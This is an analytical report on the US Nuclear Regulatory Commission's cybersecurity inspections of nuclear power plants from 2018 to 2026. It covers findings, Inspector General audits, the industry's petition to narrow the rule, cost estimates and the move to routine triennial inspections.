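By 20 August 2018 the NRC had completed 13 inspections, and Beardsley named three areas where licensees needed more guidance: portable media and mobile devices, how often they had to repeat monitoring and assessments, and the assessment of critical digital assets, especially the distinction between direct and indirect ones. Portable devices and asset assessments had already caused difficulty in the interim inspections.

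#### Scanning stations

During the interim inspections, the main concern with portable devices had been how staff handled them. Inspectors now also questioned whether the stations that scan these devices for malware, often called kiosks, were secure. Beardsley reports that the controls on the kiosks might not have been sufficient to ensure that they worked properly. An attacker who tampered with a kiosk could get malware past it and onto any equipment that relied on its scans, and the plant's log would still record every scan as clean.

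USA analysed the findings from all the plants inspected in 2018. The two most frequent subjects were the assessment of kiosks and the implementation of controls. Portable devices and their paperwork were also the most common subjects of minor findings. USA gives no numbers, but its ranking is more informative than the NRC's public reports for that year, which do not separate cyber findings from the rest.

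The industry wrote guidance on how to configure the kiosks. At a public meeting on 7 March 2019, the NRC agreed to accept the guidance once the industry had incorporated some comments, and most licensees then made the recommended changes. This is one of the clearer cases of the inspections leading to a specific improvement across the fleet.

#### Intervals and known flaws

The cybersecurity plans specified how often licensees had to repeat certain tasks, and many of these intervals turned out to be hard to meet in an operating plant. For example, a plan might call for a quarterly check of a device that technicians can reach safely only when the reactor is shut down for refuelling. Licensees proposed alternatives, but each inspection team had to decide whether to accept them, so two teams could easily have reached different decisions on the same proposal. The NRC and the industry eventually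 agreed on a table of acceptable alternatives.

Licensees also had to assess every critical digital asset for both known and newly announced vulnerabilities. With thousands of assets, this produced a large backlog, and inspectors saw licensees struggling to assess them adequately. The NRC and the industry responded with guidance on which vulnerabilities to address first, and most of the industry adopted it. Beardsley reports that this helped with the backlog but does not give its size before or after.

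#### Incomplete assessments

The most basic problem was the quality of the assessments. According to Beardsley, many were incomplete or lacked the detail to support the protections the licensee had chosen. When inspectors asked for an explanation, licensees had to do further research and write new documents during the inspection.

The assessments were the licensee's own argument for why each asset was safe, so missing explanations were a serious weakness. A licensee that could not explain why it had chosen some controls and omitted others probably could not be sure that they were the right ones, even if it had protected the asset properly. An inspector who received a new justification also had to decide whether it described the original reasoning or had been devised later to defend the choice.

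Licensees improved during the round because they could learn from inspections at other plants and find similar faults in their own assessments before the NRC arrived. To help with this, USA kept a database of the issues found at every plant and compared them with its members' programmes. In 2018 it also carried out practice assessments at six plants, and late that year it decided to revise its procedure for them to match the NRC inspectors' focus.

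This kind of preparation corrects real faults, but it also makes later inspections less useful as a measure of security, because a plant may fix what inspectors are known to look for and leave other weaknesses alone. The improvement was also incomplete, since the NRC still identified poor assessments as a problem in its 2019 review of the programme.

#### How many findings

The NRC's public reports for 2018 and 2019 give only the total number of security findings, without showing how many concerned cybersecurity. The reports for 2020 and 2021 break the totals down by inspection area.

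| Year | Cyber inspections | Cyber findings | All security findings at plants | Of these, above very low significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | No breakdown | 101 | 0 |
| 2019 | About 15 to 20 (estimate) | No breakdown | 97 | 1 |
| 2020 | 13 | 33 | 65 | 6 |
| 2021 | 7 | 20 | 60 | 2 |

The 2018 total excludes force-on-force inspections, which the totals for later years include. The last column combines findings rated above green with violations rated above severity level IV, the lowest level in traditional enforcement.

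Cybersecurity accounted for just over half of all security findings at plants in 2020 and a third in 2021. Cyber inspections averaged about 2.5 findings each in 2020 and 2.9 in 2021. The other security areas combined, such as access control and fitness for duty, averaged about one finding for every seven inspections in both years.

A cyber inspection was a broad first look at a new programme by four people over two weeks, while many of the other inspections were narrower checks of programmes that the NRC had been inspecting for years, so the difference in rates does not mean that cybersecurity was 20 times worse than the plants' other defences. But the high rate shows that licensees were still falling short of their plans three or four years after most had declared full implementation. The rate did not decline between 2020 and 2021. Findings fell from 33 to 20 because there were fewer inspections.

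If the average for those two years held for all 57 licensees, the whole round would have produced about 150 findings. The true figure could be higher, because the first plants had less guidance and fewer examples to learn from.

The NRC wrote that cybersecurity, access control and access authorization (the vetting of people who may enter) had the most findings in 2020, and that this was consistent with previous years. It repeated the statement for 2021, although access authorization had only two findings that year and several other areas had more. The NRC may have carried the sentence over from one report to the next, so the statement is weak evidence about 2018 and 2019.

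#### Findings above green

No cyber finding above green is known from this round, but one cannot be ruled out from the public record. In 2017 the NRC rated 107 of its 110 security findings as very low in significance, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NRC releases unclassified report on nuclear security inspections in 2017*. The other three probably did not involve cybersecurity, because the only full-implementation inspections that year were the two pilots. For 2018, the NRC rated every finding at the plants as very low in significance.

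The NRC reported one finding above green for 2019 but did not say which area it was in. Beardsley wrote around the end of that year that all findings from the cyber inspections so far had been of very low safety significance, so the finding above green probably did not concern cybersecurity.

There is no such statement for 2020 or 2021. In 2020 the NRC recorded one finding above green and five violations above severity level IV, and in 2021 it recorded one of each. It kept the details in the restricted edition of its reports. Any of these eight findings and violations could have concerned cybersecurity. The five violations from 2020 are especially hard to interpret because they did not necessarily involve actual harm.

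#### Discretion

The NRC seems to have stopped excusing most cyber violations when it moved from the interim milestones to full implementation. The table for 2015 had a footnote excluding cyber findings, but the tables for 2018 to 2021 do not, and the last two explicitly include 53 of them. USA also describes ordinary and minor findings in its analysis of 2018.

The NRC may still have used discretion in individual cases, which the published totals would not show. But the general policy of leniency for good-faith efforts had evidently ended by 2020, and probably in 2017 or 2018. The change had little effect on licensees because, for a typical violation, they still only had to correct the problem. It mattered more to the public, who could now see how many findings the inspections produced, at least for the last two years.

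### The Inspector General's 2019 audit

The NRC's Inspector General began another audit of the programme in August 2018, when inspectors had visited about a quarter of the licensees. The auditors worked until March 2019 and published their report on 4 June. They examined whether the inspections provided reasonable assurance that licensees adequately protected their digital systems, whereas the 2014 audit had dealt with how the NRC managed its inspections.

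In October and November 2018, the auditors observed inspections at Browns Ferry in Alabama, Susquehanna in Pennsylvania and Waterford 3 in Louisiana, each conducted by a team from a different NRC region. They also attended Security Issues Forum meetings and public meetings about the inspections. They interviewed NRC staff at headquarters and in all four regions, along with representatives of licensees and NEI. They also reviewed data on inspections, hiring and departures.

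The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the inspections "generally provide reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. Its auditors based this conclusion on how the inspections were designed and carried out. They did not test any plant's defences or report how many weaknesses the inspectors had missed. Their two main criticisms concerned what the inspections measured and who would conduct them in future.

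#### Checking compliance

The auditors found that the inspections were "largely programmatic and compliance based". Inspectors mainly verified that a licensee had set up the elements of its programme and that these worked together. The NRC wants its oversight to be performance based as well, meaning focused on measurable results. For other aspects of plant performance it uses indicators that licensees report regularly, but it had none for cybersecurity.

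For malware protection, for example, an inspector checking compliance asks whether the diesel generator's controller has the protection the plan requires and whether the licensee has documented it. A performance measure might instead be how long the plant takes to install a security update after the vendor releases it, or how often the protection detects a harmless test file on a copy of the controller.

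The auditors drew on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that publishes technical standards. NIST suggests measuring areas such as software updates, equipment configurations and antivirus management. It recommends testing in a laboratory or on a replica, or collecting information passively from the live network, because ordinary security-testing tools can disrupt industrial control systems.

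Licensees already tested vendors' updates for their own systems, used laboratories to configure new equipment, and had installed tools that monitored boundary devices, logs and antivirus software in real time. Inspectors could have asked for the information this produced, and sometimes did look at logs, but the NRC had not settled on a standard set of measures.

The auditors attributed this to technical and regulatory difficulties. Nuclear plants mix old and modern control equipment, and licensees have to consider whether a security measure could interfere with a continuous process. The NRC had also committed to verifying that every licensee had implemented its plan before changing the programme. This last reason is fairly persuasive, because switching to a different test halfway through would have left the NRC without a common baseline for the fleet. But the NRC could have started collecting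 measurements alongside the existing inspections before they were all finished.

#### Unpredictable hours

None of the 18 inspections in 2018 fell within the procedure's estimated range of hours. Two-thirds took longer, including four that ran more than 30 percent over the estimate, so the other third must have taken less time.

The auditors saw this mainly as a problem of planning and efficiency. Inspection hours depended on the site, the state of its documentation and how well the licensee had prepared. Licensees had to commit considerable resources to supporting an inspection team without knowing how long it would need. The auditors described the broad inspection as effective but concluded that the NRC could not sustain it beyond the current round.

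The variation in hours also raises the question of whether inspections were consistent, which the auditors did not pursue. A short inspection may mean that the plant had excellent records or that the team looked less closely. Comparing hours with the number of findings at each plant would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the auditors published no such comparison, although they had reviewed inspection data.

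#### Staff and contractors

Some of the staffing problems found in the 2014 audit remained. Of the 224 people in the regional divisions that supplied the inspectors, 59 could already retire in March 2019, and 12 more would be able to by the end of fiscal year 2020. That would raise the share eligible to retire from 26 to 32 percent, slightly above the figure for the NRC as a whole. Only some of these people inspected cybersecurity, so the numbers indicate a general risk, not how many cyber inspectors the NRC stood to lose. Across the agency, far more people were leaving than joining.

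Inspectors took introductory and advanced cyber training, but their work on other inspections made it hard to keep their skills current. The NRC had no full-time staff with technical expertise comparable to its contractors'. The auditors considered the contractors' support critical, but staff did not know how much, if at all, the NRC would use them in future. Without them, each team would lose the half of its members with the most specialised knowledge of cyber attacks.

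#### The recommendations

Unlike in 2014, the auditors made two recommendations. The first was that the NRC use its workforce planning to identify missing skills and decide how to acquire them, for example through more flexible hiring, internal rotations or outside training. The second was that it develop performance measures, such as testing or log analysis, that licensees could use to show that their programmes remained effective.

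The second recommendation addressed the main weakness of the inspections, but its wording gave the NRC wide discretion. Testing a replica controller with a realistic attack and counting log entries would both qualify, although they provide very different evidence about whether a plant could withstand an attacker. The auditors also did not specify who should do the testing or how demanding it should be.

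NRC managers generally agreed with the recommendations and offered no formal comments. On 3 July the agency sent the Inspector General its planned actions and target dates with a memorandum, Dorman's *Staff Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Audit* (2019). By then NRC staff were conducting their own assessment of the programme, and inspectors still had to visit more than half of the licensees under the old procedure.

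## 2014–2021: industry cost complaints and the NRC's reassessment

While the NRC was inspecting the interim milestones, licensees complained that the rule made them protect too many devices. A hypothetical plant with 1,000 critical digital assets would have had to assess each one against 147 controls, for a total of 147,000 assessments, many of them for devices whose failure would not endanger the public. According to the NRC, real plants had "hundreds, if not thousands" of critical digital assets.

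The NRC had expected much less work. In 2008, while preparing the rule, it allowed each site 2,000 hours of an IT manager's time and 3,000 hours of IT staff time to assess its systems and set up the programme. Spread over 147,000 assessments, those 5,000 hours come to about two minutes each, even if none were used to set up the programme. If each assessment took 15 minutes at the NRC's staff rate of $100 an hour, the plant in the example would spend about $3.7 million on assessments alone. A plant with many identical transmitters could reuse much of the work, so some sites would have needed less time.

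### What the NRC expected the rule to cost

The NRC's 2008 figures for each site come from a draft appendix, NRC's *Incremental Licensee Activities and Cost Equations for Individual Provisions*.

| Cost per site | One-time | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the cybersecurity plan | $19,200 | – |
| Manager and staff time to assess systems and set up the programme | $600,000 | – |
| Equipment and installation, then maintenance | $375,000 | $75,000 |
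| One hour of training for 2,000 people | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,194,200 | $275,000 |

The yearly figure looks especially low because it excludes the cost of staff to run the programme. Licensees would have to monitor their assets, deal with newly announced vulnerabilities and repeat assessments for as long as the plant operated. One specialist working 2,000 hours a year at the NRC's staff rate would cost $200,000 and raise the annual total by almost three-quarters.

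The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* estimated that a package of security rules that included cybersecurity would cost an average site a one-time $1.78 million, plus $594,600 a year after that. Cybersecurity accounted for about two-thirds of the one-time cost. The NRC described the benefits in words, without putting a monetary value on them, and concluded that they justified the costs. When the costs turned out to be higher than estimated, nobody could use the analysis to tell whether the rule was still worth it.

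### NEI's petition

NEI petitioned the NRC to change the rule on 12 June 2014 (PRM-73-18). In *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, NEI's chief nuclear officer, Pietrangelo (2014), argued that licensees were spending time and money on equipment with no connection to radiological sabotage, such as fax machines, pagers, hand-held calibration devices and calculators used by emergency preparedness staff.

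NEI wanted to replace the rule's list of safety, security and emergency preparedness functions with two categories: equipment necessary to prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel, and equipment whose failure would cause a scram (a rapid reactor shutdown).

NEI included the second category because the industry preferred to deal with one cybersecurity regulator. Without it, some equipment on the power-generating side of the plant would have fallen under the electricity grid's cybersecurity standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves.

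The change could have sharply reduced the number of assets covered by the cybersecurity rule. In an industry benchmarking exercise, NEI found that fewer than 10 percent of the identified assets were associated with safety-related functions and fewer than 1 percent had a connection to radiological sabotage. At a plant with 1,000 assets, fewer than ten would fall into the radiological sabotage category, and they would require under 1,470 control assessments, compared with 147,000 for all 1,000 assets. The scram category would add some back, but NEI did not estimate how many. NEI expected licensees to protect the excluded equipment "consistent with prudent business practices", but NRC inspectors could not have enforced this under the cybersecurity rule.

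The organisation seeking the change supplied the benchmark, and its petition does not explain how the plants decided that an asset had a connection to sabotage. The two sides disagreed on how to decide this. A licensee that counted only direct causes would get a much smaller number than one that also counted devices an attacker could use to reach other equipment.

#### Costs without dollar figures

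NEI's petition contains no dollar estimate of the rule's cost. At a closed briefing on 19 February 2014, two licensees gave the NRC's commissioners a detailed account of their spending. Pietrangelo reports only that both expected full implementation to cost substantially more than the NRC had estimated. He blames the large number of assets that were not safety-related. There was also a staffing cost. People with access to or extensive knowledge of the covered systems need repeated background checks and psychological assessments, so a longer list of assets could mean screening more employees.

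Two years later, NEI gave a more detailed estimate of the cost of a cybersecurity rule that the NRC was considering for eight facilities that process nuclear fuel. The NRC had estimated that implementing the rule would cost $273,000 per facility. Drawing partly on the experience of reactor licensees, NEI's Ashkeboussi (2016), in *Fuel Cycle Facility Cyber Security Implementation Costs*, estimated an average of $1.8 million, with a range from $892,000 to $2.8 million.

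The breakdown only partly supports the complaint about paperwork. About two-thirds of the $1.5 million gap came from training, hardware, software, testing and similar items. NEI estimated $600,000 for hardware and installation, compared with the NRC's $120,000, and added $300,000 for software. Identifying assets and addressing their controls accounted for less than a third of the gap. Ashkeboussi also wrote that costs did not rise in direct proportion to the number of vital assets, since some sites could achieve economies of scale.

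A typical fuel facility might have only a dozen vital assets, so assessments would matter less there than at a reactor with 1,000. Still, the comparison suggests that a shorter asset list would not necessarily reduce a plant's spending in proportion, because a plant needs monitoring software, trained staff and network boundaries whether it has 300 critical assets or 1,000.

#### What the violations showed

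NEI published one set of figures that the NRC's annual reports had left out. The NRC had completed 24 milestone inspections by 1 March 2014. It found 20 violations at 17 sites under Milestone 2, which covers identifying critical assets, and 21 at 18 sites under Milestone 6, which covers protecting assets that could affect critical safety equipment. Thirteen of the Milestone 6 violations directly concerned the identification of assets.

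NEI cited the 33 identification violations as evidence that the rule was unclear. That is plausible for the 20 under Milestone 2, which covered every kind of critical asset. The other 13, under Milestone 6, fit NEI's case less well. Milestone 6 dealt with equipment in target sets, which are combinations of equipment whose loss would probably lead to core damage, and NEI's narrower rule would still have covered that equipment. Licensees were therefore having trouble identifying some of the assets NEI wanted them to concentrate on.

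NEI also asked the NRC to continue its enforcement discretion until the rule change was finished. The NRC took seven years to decide and then refused to change the rule, so granting this request as written would have meant excusing violations throughout most of the full-implementation inspections.

### Comments and refusal

The NRC invited comments until 8 December 2014 and received 19 submissions. Fifteen supported the petition, two opposed it and two made other observations about the rule. At least 12 came from plant operators or their alliances, judging by the list in NRC's *PRM-73-18* (2020), so the count mainly shows that the industry supported its own association's petition.

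One supporter wrote that inspectors had treated backup valve-position indicators as critical, which added hundreds of components to the programme. An operator might consult such an indicator in an abnormal situation, but the commenter argued that a false reading would at most delay the response. Two other supporters wrote that spending on the rule left less money for plant modifications that could improve safety.

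Opponents argued that attacks on important-to-safety functions could contribute to a core melt, and that a plant could not notify emergency responders if an attack disabled its communications. One also pointed out that a well-meaning employee could carry malware across an air gap on a memory stick, which is a reason to protect ordinary maintenance equipment even though it cannot damage a reactor by itself.

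Eleven submissions suggested making the change through a separate rule on reporting cyber incidents, which the NRC was finishing at the time. NEI opposed that rule too, partly because it would use the same broad scope, according to industry slides published by the NRC. The NRC issued the reporting rule in November 2015 without addressing the petition.

The petition was still pending in July 2020, when the NRC emailed NEI an update on its progress (Lopez, 2020, *Status Update*). The NRC denied it on 10 August 2021, more than seven years after NEI submitted it.

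#### The dispute over intent

NEI had argued that the rule's original purpose was to prevent radiological sabotage, and that the NRC had added the broad list of functions to the final text in 2009 without giving anyone a chance to comment. NEI wanted licensees to protect the same equipment against cyber attack as against the other parts of the design basis threat, such as truck bombs and armed assault.

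The NRC (2021) replied that its 2006 proposal already covered computers whose compromise would adversely affect safety, security or emergency preparedness, and that the final list only made this explicit. The agency also rejected the idea that sabotage meant only direct damage to the core or spent fuel, because an attacker can use one device to reach something more important. It had deliberately included emergency preparedness systems because they limit the consequences of successful sabotage.

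The NRC has the stronger argument. NEI's own petition quotes the regulatory definition of radiological sabotage, which includes acts that could "directly or indirectly" endanger the public. The comparison with truck bombs also fails for connected equipment. A bomb damages what is near it, so a barrier can protect a defined set of pumps and cables, but an attacker on a network may start from an unimportant device and reach a controller elsewhere in the plant.

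The rule requires protection only where an attack could adversely affect one of the covered functions. The NRC agreed that some devices on NEI's list might not need protection, and left each licensee to decide by analyzing its own site. It also accepted that existing measures, such as physical barriers and network isolation, could be enough for some critical assets.

#### Who made the lists so long?

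The NRC conceded that its cost estimate had been too low because licensees had identified far more critical assets than it expected, but it did not publish a corrected figure. It attributed the problem largely to licensees' "conservative approach" to identifying assets, and wanted to fix this by revising guidance rather than changing the rule.

That explanation leaves out the effect of inspections. An inspector could cite a licensee for leaving a device off the list, but including an unnecessary device cost only money. With 33 identification violations in the first 24 inspections, a sensible manager would include any doubtful device. The NRC's 2019 consultation supports this reading. According to Morgan Lewis, those consulted named past inspections as one cause of the scoping problem, along with overly broad definitions and how the rule and guidance were interpreted.

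### Relief without changing the rule

The NRC had begun to reduce the burden before NEI petitioned. In February 2014 it endorsed NEI 13-10, a guide that lets licensees apply fewer controls to assets whose compromise would have less serious consequences. NEI called this helpful but insufficient, since licensees still had to put those assets through the programme. By its sixth revision, in August 2017, the guide also used a consequence-based approach to screening assets.

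Under such an approach, for example, the licensee first asks whether compromising the disputed valve-position indicator could adversely affect a safety function. If not, the indicator is not a critical digital asset and needs no further assessment under the rule. If operators use it in an abnormal situation and a false reading might matter, it remains a critical digital asset.

The licensee then considers how the indicator could cause harm. If the indicator cannot move the valve, and operators have another instrument that would reveal a false reading before anyone acted on it, the licensee could class the indicator as indirect. It would then typically need about 10 percent of the controls, or 15 instead of 147. For 200 such indicators, this would avoid about 26,400 control assessments.

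Many of the avoided assessments might have had no practical value. If the indicator has no user accounts, an engineer gains little by documenting why password rules do not apply. But the classification depends on the second instrument reading correctly. If technicians calibrate both instruments with the same infected laptop, both could show the same false position. A review of each device separately could miss the danger from the shared laptop.

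NEI also revised NEI 08-09, the plan template, to address how licensees should apply controls. Plants that had done the work before the addenda came out would save mainly on later maintenance and reassessment.

The NRC could also give a licensee more time, as it did when it approved a new Milestone 8 date for the Cook plant in Michigan. An extension only postpones the cost at a plant that will run for decades. It can be worth much more to an owner about to close its reactor, because the owner may never have to protect equipment needed only during operation. The same reasoning could support an exemption for a closing plant, provided the exemption does not cover equipment that cools or guards the spent fuel left on site.

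### The 2019 assessment

In January 2019, ten years after issuing its cybersecurity rule, the NRC began to review the rule, its guidance and its inspections, partly to help it decide on NEI's petition. The NRC's published list for the first meeting included NEI, Entergy, Duke Energy, Exelon and NextEra. According to Morgan Lewis, the assessment team gathered views from licensees, NEI, FERC staff, the NRC's cybersecurity staff at headquarters and its regional inspectors.

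These groups knew the programme well, but licensees had a financial interest in narrowing it, and NRC staff were assessing their own work. The groups that Morgan Lewis names do not include the petition's opponents or independent specialists in attacking control systems, although outsiders could comment at public meetings the NRC held.

On one slide of *NRC Power Reactor Cyber Security Today and Tomorrow*, Beardsley (2021) describes the team as independent and the exercise as a self-assessment. "Self-assessment" is more accurate, because the team's leader worked in the Cyber Security Branch, the NRC unit that Beardsley headed (Bergemann, 2019, *Meeting Summary of the Category 2 Public Meeting on June 17, 2019*).

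#### Findings

The main finding was that licensees were protecting many assets that might pose no risk to public health and safety. People consulted also wanted clearer rules for noncritical digital equipment, controls better suited to industrial equipment, and a different kind of inspection. Some suggested bringing the NRC's policy closer to the electricity grid's cybersecurity standards.

The request for better-suited controls deserved as much attention as the asset lists. Office computers can usually tolerate a restart or an automatic update, but a plant controller may have to run for months without interruption. When a security control is written for office equipment, a plant may have to write a long explanation of why it does not apply, or make a change that leaves the controller less reliable. Some commenters had raised the reliability concern in 2014, and the NRC later replied that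 it knew of no evidence that security controls had reduced the effectiveness of digital assets.

#### What the public saw

The NRC released an executive summary of the assessment, as Morgan Lewis (2019) reported, and presented its results at a public meeting on 17 June. It also held a closed meeting with stakeholders. The public material gives the general conclusions, but not the number of assets licensees had over-classified, the cost of over-classifying them or the controls licensees considered unsuitable.

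Some secrecy was reasonable, because a list of lightly protected devices would help an attacker. Fleet-wide totals would be much less sensitive. For example, the NRC could have reported what percentage of their emergency preparedness assets licensees considered unnecessary, and how often its inspectors agreed. Without such figures, outsiders could not check the main finding.

### The action plan

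On 6 August 2019 the director responsible for physical and cyber security told staff to draft an action plan by 20 September. In her memorandum, *Nuclear Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment Next Steps and Action Plan* (Helton, 2019), she also told them to start revising the scope of emergency preparedness assets at once, without waiting for her to approve the plan. In the longer term, she wanted a more performance-based inspection programme, including performance indicators. This matched a recommendation the NRC's Inspector General had made two months earlier.

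Helton also required staff to check that a change would not harm other parts of the programme or create an unreasonable risk to the public, and that all the guidance remained consistent. Where necessary, they had to perform a backfit analysis, which the NRC uses to decide whether a new requirement on existing plants is justified.

The NRC called the new approach "risk-informed", which normally means considering both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The work on which assets were in scope had no measured probability of attack to use, so it relied mainly on consequences.

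*2019 Cyber Security Assessment Action Plan* (Beardsley, 2019) gives a separate target date for each class of asset and for the future inspection programme. Lawson-Jenkins, who had presented the lessons of the milestone inspections, led the plan overall.

| Part of the plan | Target | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness assets | February 2020 | NRC had reviewed NEI's proposal |
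| Balance-of-plant assets (the power-generating side) | May 2020 | NRC had reviewed NEI's proposal |
| Safety-related and important-to-safety assets | May 2020 | NRC had reviewed NEI's proposal |
| Security assets | June 2020 | Not among the proposals the NRC reported reviewing |
| Future inspection programme | December 2020 | In March, NRC planned a revised procedure for July and inspections from 2022 |

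The NRC described the three reviews when it refused the petition in August 2021. NEI intended to put the proposals into its guidance documents and submit them for endorsement, so they were not yet a settled part of the endorsed guidance. The NRC expected the changes to reduce the number of critical assets and therefore licensees' costs, but published no estimate of either reduction.

The NRC allowed licensees to consider alternative ways of protecting emergency preparedness functions. For example, a plant might have a digital radio and a separate telephone system for contacting local authorities. If an attack disabled the radio, staff could still use the telephone, so the plant could reasonably spend less on securing the radio, as long as the same attack could not disable both.

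This kind of relief met part of NEI's request, even though the NRC refused to remove emergency preparedness from the rule. The licensee still has to justify the lighter protection, and an inspector can challenge it. NEI's proposal would instead have excluded the radio from the rule unless it was necessary to prevent core damage or spent fuel sabotage, or its failure would cause a scram.

The plan set a June 2020 target for near-term changes to the controls themselves but no date for long-term ones, which it marked as a low priority for the industry. Licensees may have expected to gain less from redesigning controls than from shortening the lists of items the controls applied to. Work on measuring performance was also slow. In September 2021, more than two years after the 2019 audit, the NRC told its Office of the Inspector General that it was still addressing the recommendation through the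 action plan.

### Paperwork or protection

The industry claimed that it could drop most of the work without making plants less secure. The NRC claimed that NEI's proposed rule change would increase the risk, but that its own revised guidance would keep critical assets adequately protected. Neither published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

A reduction in the number of control assessments does not show whether a plant has lost protection, because an assessment can end in several ways. The engineer may install a safeguard, show that an existing measure is good enough, or explain that the control does not apply. Dropping an assessment just saves paperwork if the control does not apply, but it removes protection if the assessment would have led the plant to disable an unused port or start checking a device's software for changes.

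A direct test would compare the same assets before and after reclassification. The NRC could choose 50 assets at several plants, record which safeguards were working on each, and check again two years later. If the licensees had cut only paperwork, the safeguards would be unchanged. If they had stopped updating software or reviewing logs, the NRC could ask whether anything else provided the same protection. It could publish the totals without naming a plant or a device.

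This comparison would still not show whether the remaining safeguards were sufficient. To find out, testers could build a replica containing an indirect asset, the equipment connected to it and the laptop that technicians use on both, then try to reach a critical controller from the indirect asset. If they reached it, the licensee had judged the consequences too narrowly. A failed attempt would be more reassuring if the testers had enough time and the replica closely matched the plant, including its maintenance routine.

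Lighter treatment probably removed little besides paperwork for a stand-alone calculator or a simple indicator with an independent backup. The case for lighter treatment is weaker when equipment shares a network, a supplier's software or a maintenance laptop with something important. Many plant devices probably fall between these extremes, and no one can tell from a fleet-wide rule of thumb such as "10 percent of the controls" which of them a licensee has classified correctly.

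Under the broad reading, licensees had reason to list too many critical assets. Once the NRC accepted consequence-based arguments for leaving assets out, each successful argument saved the licensee money, so listing too few became the more likely mistake. Inspectors drew their samples from the licensee's list of critical assets, so they would probably miss a device that the licensee had wrongly removed. They could find such mistakes with little effort by sampling from a list of the assets that the licensee had judged not to be critical. The NRC had once requested such a list from Cook.

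## 2022–2026: routine inspections, their findings and the reduced schedule

The NRC finished inspecting full implementation in July 2021. It then added cybersecurity to the baseline programme, the routine inspections that every operating plant receives. Inspectors first used the new procedure in February 2022, and until the end of 2025 they were supposed to visit each plant every two years. In 2026 the NRC lengthened the interval to three years and cut the contractors on each team from two to one.

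### One week on site

Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2021), two regional inspectors and two contractors spent one week at a plant, half as long as in the previous round. The NRC budgeted 70 hours for the two inspectors' visit, not counting the contractors' time.

The NRC kept the previous round's sequence of three information requests. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, inspectors were supposed to send the first request 120 days before the visit and the second eight weeks before. The licensee had 36 days to answer the first and four weeks to answer the second. The third went out on the Friday before the visit, with answers due by the first day on site.

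The team had three and a half days for walkdowns, interviews and discussions of possible violations. It spent the rest of the fourth day and the morning of the fifth settling its findings, then presented them to the licensee.

Because the NRC had already checked that each licensee had carried out its whole plan, inspectors concentrated on changes. If a plant had replaced the digital controller of an emergency diesel generator, for example, they could ask how the licensee had assessed the new controller, what it had required of the supplier and whether it had closed unneeded ports. If nothing had changed, they picked at least three systems to inspect, including one security system and one that was safety-related or important to safety.

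The procedure had five parts: monitoring and assessment, layered defences, changes to equipment, the programme itself (including training and incident response), and the correction of earlier problems. The NRC set a target of four "inspection requirements" per visit, with a minimum of three and a maximum of five. These requirements are probably the five parts, in which case a team could skip two and still complete the inspection.

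### Metrics and performance tests

The NRC also gave licensees two voluntary ways to show how well their defences worked.

The first was to send inspectors a set of performance metrics before the visit. Most of these count failures, such as unauthorised portable devices connected to critical assets, missed malware scans, unmitigated software flaws, and former employees whose access the licensee removed too late. An inspector who learned that a plant had missed 30 scans since the last visit would know to start with its malware scanning.

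The NRC has not set an unacceptable level for any of these counts, although it has set such levels for its performance indicators elsewhere in reactor oversight.

Some of the metrics are also hard to interpret, such as the number of times malicious code passed a boundary device undetected. A licensee can count only the cases it discovered later, so a zero could mean that nothing got through or that nobody noticed.

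Licensees have little reason to volunteer metrics. Providing them does not reduce the hours budgeted for an inspection, so the main benefit is a better-prepared team.

#### Attacking a copy of the network

The second option is a performance test. The licensee builds a virtual network that reasonably matches the plant's and runs a cyber attack against it while the NRC watches. For example, testers might start from a simulated office computer and try to reach a copy of the diesel generator's controller. Inspectors could then see whether the boundary stopped them and whether anyone noticed the attempt, which a written assessment cannot show.

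The test must take place at least 120 days before the inspection week so that the team can decide what to leave out. If inspectors find that the licensee has documented the results of its testing programme and that the test was "authentic and realistic", they can treat several checks as complete, including those on monitoring and on the plant's ability to detect, respond to and recover from an attack. Depending on its type, the test can also replace parts of the checks on network boundaries, user access and equipment changes.

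Under the 2021 procedure, a successful test cut the inspection from 70 hours to 42, including up to seven for observing the test, and the team could shrink by one inspector. The current version of NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity*, issued in March 2026, allows about 45 hours, with up to 15 for observation. The extra observation time is an improvement, because seven hours was less than a working day for judging both the copy and the attack.

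The NRC also narrowed the credit given for tests. In 2021 a successful test could replace the whole check on portable devices, but the 2026 version does not allow this. The change was sensible because an attack on a virtual network reveals little about whether technicians scan their laptops.

The inspection report omits the test results, including any weaknesses the licensee has to repair. The NRC treats them as part of the self-monitoring that licensees already have to do. This encourages honest testing, since a licensee that finds a weakness does not add to its record of findings. But the results are presumably left out of the annual totals too, so the public would not learn how often the attacks succeeded.

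Licensees have no such choice in tests of their defenses against armed attacks. The NRC says that its inspectors design mock assaults to exploit potential weaknesses at each plant, and that it runs these exercises every three years.

#### How the options closed the 2019 recommendation

The NRC first issued the new procedure on 3 September 2021. A week later, the head of its security office asked the Inspector General to close the 2019 recommendation on performance measures because the procedure enabled licensees to use metrics and tests (Gavrilas, 2021, *Staff Response Update to the Office of the Inspector General's Audit*). On 15 September, the acting head of audits agreed that the NRC had met the intent of the recommendation (Rivera, 2021, *Status of Recommendations*).

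That was five months before anyone used the procedure in an inspection. The NRC had developed some measures, but it would get evidence from them only if licensees chose to adopt them. The Inspector General could have kept the recommendation open until at least a few plants were using them.

It is unclear whether any plant has run a performance test or submitted metrics. In December 2021, one unnamed licensee was drafting a procedure for such tests. The NRC dropped its note about this draft from the 2026 version, which does not mention a finished procedure. The Inspector General's auditors, who examined the programme in 2025 and early 2026, did not report that any licensee had done either.

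The savings may be too small to attract many licensees. A successful test now saves about 25 hours of inspection every three years. The NRC charges licensees by the hour for inspections, but building an accurate copy of a plant's network and keeping it up to date probably costs much more than the fees for 25 hours. A company with several similar plants has more reason to build a test facility, because its plants can share one if the company shows that the facility accurately represents each site.

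### Fewer inspections and smaller teams

The NRC reduced its inspections under pressure from Congress and the President. Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, concerns improving oversight and inspections. The NRC told Congress that it had identified several physical security and cybersecurity initiatives meant to remove redundancies and tie inspections more closely to risk. As part of its work under the Act, it also revised its general instructions for reactor inspections, telling inspectors to keep to the minimum number of samples in each procedure.

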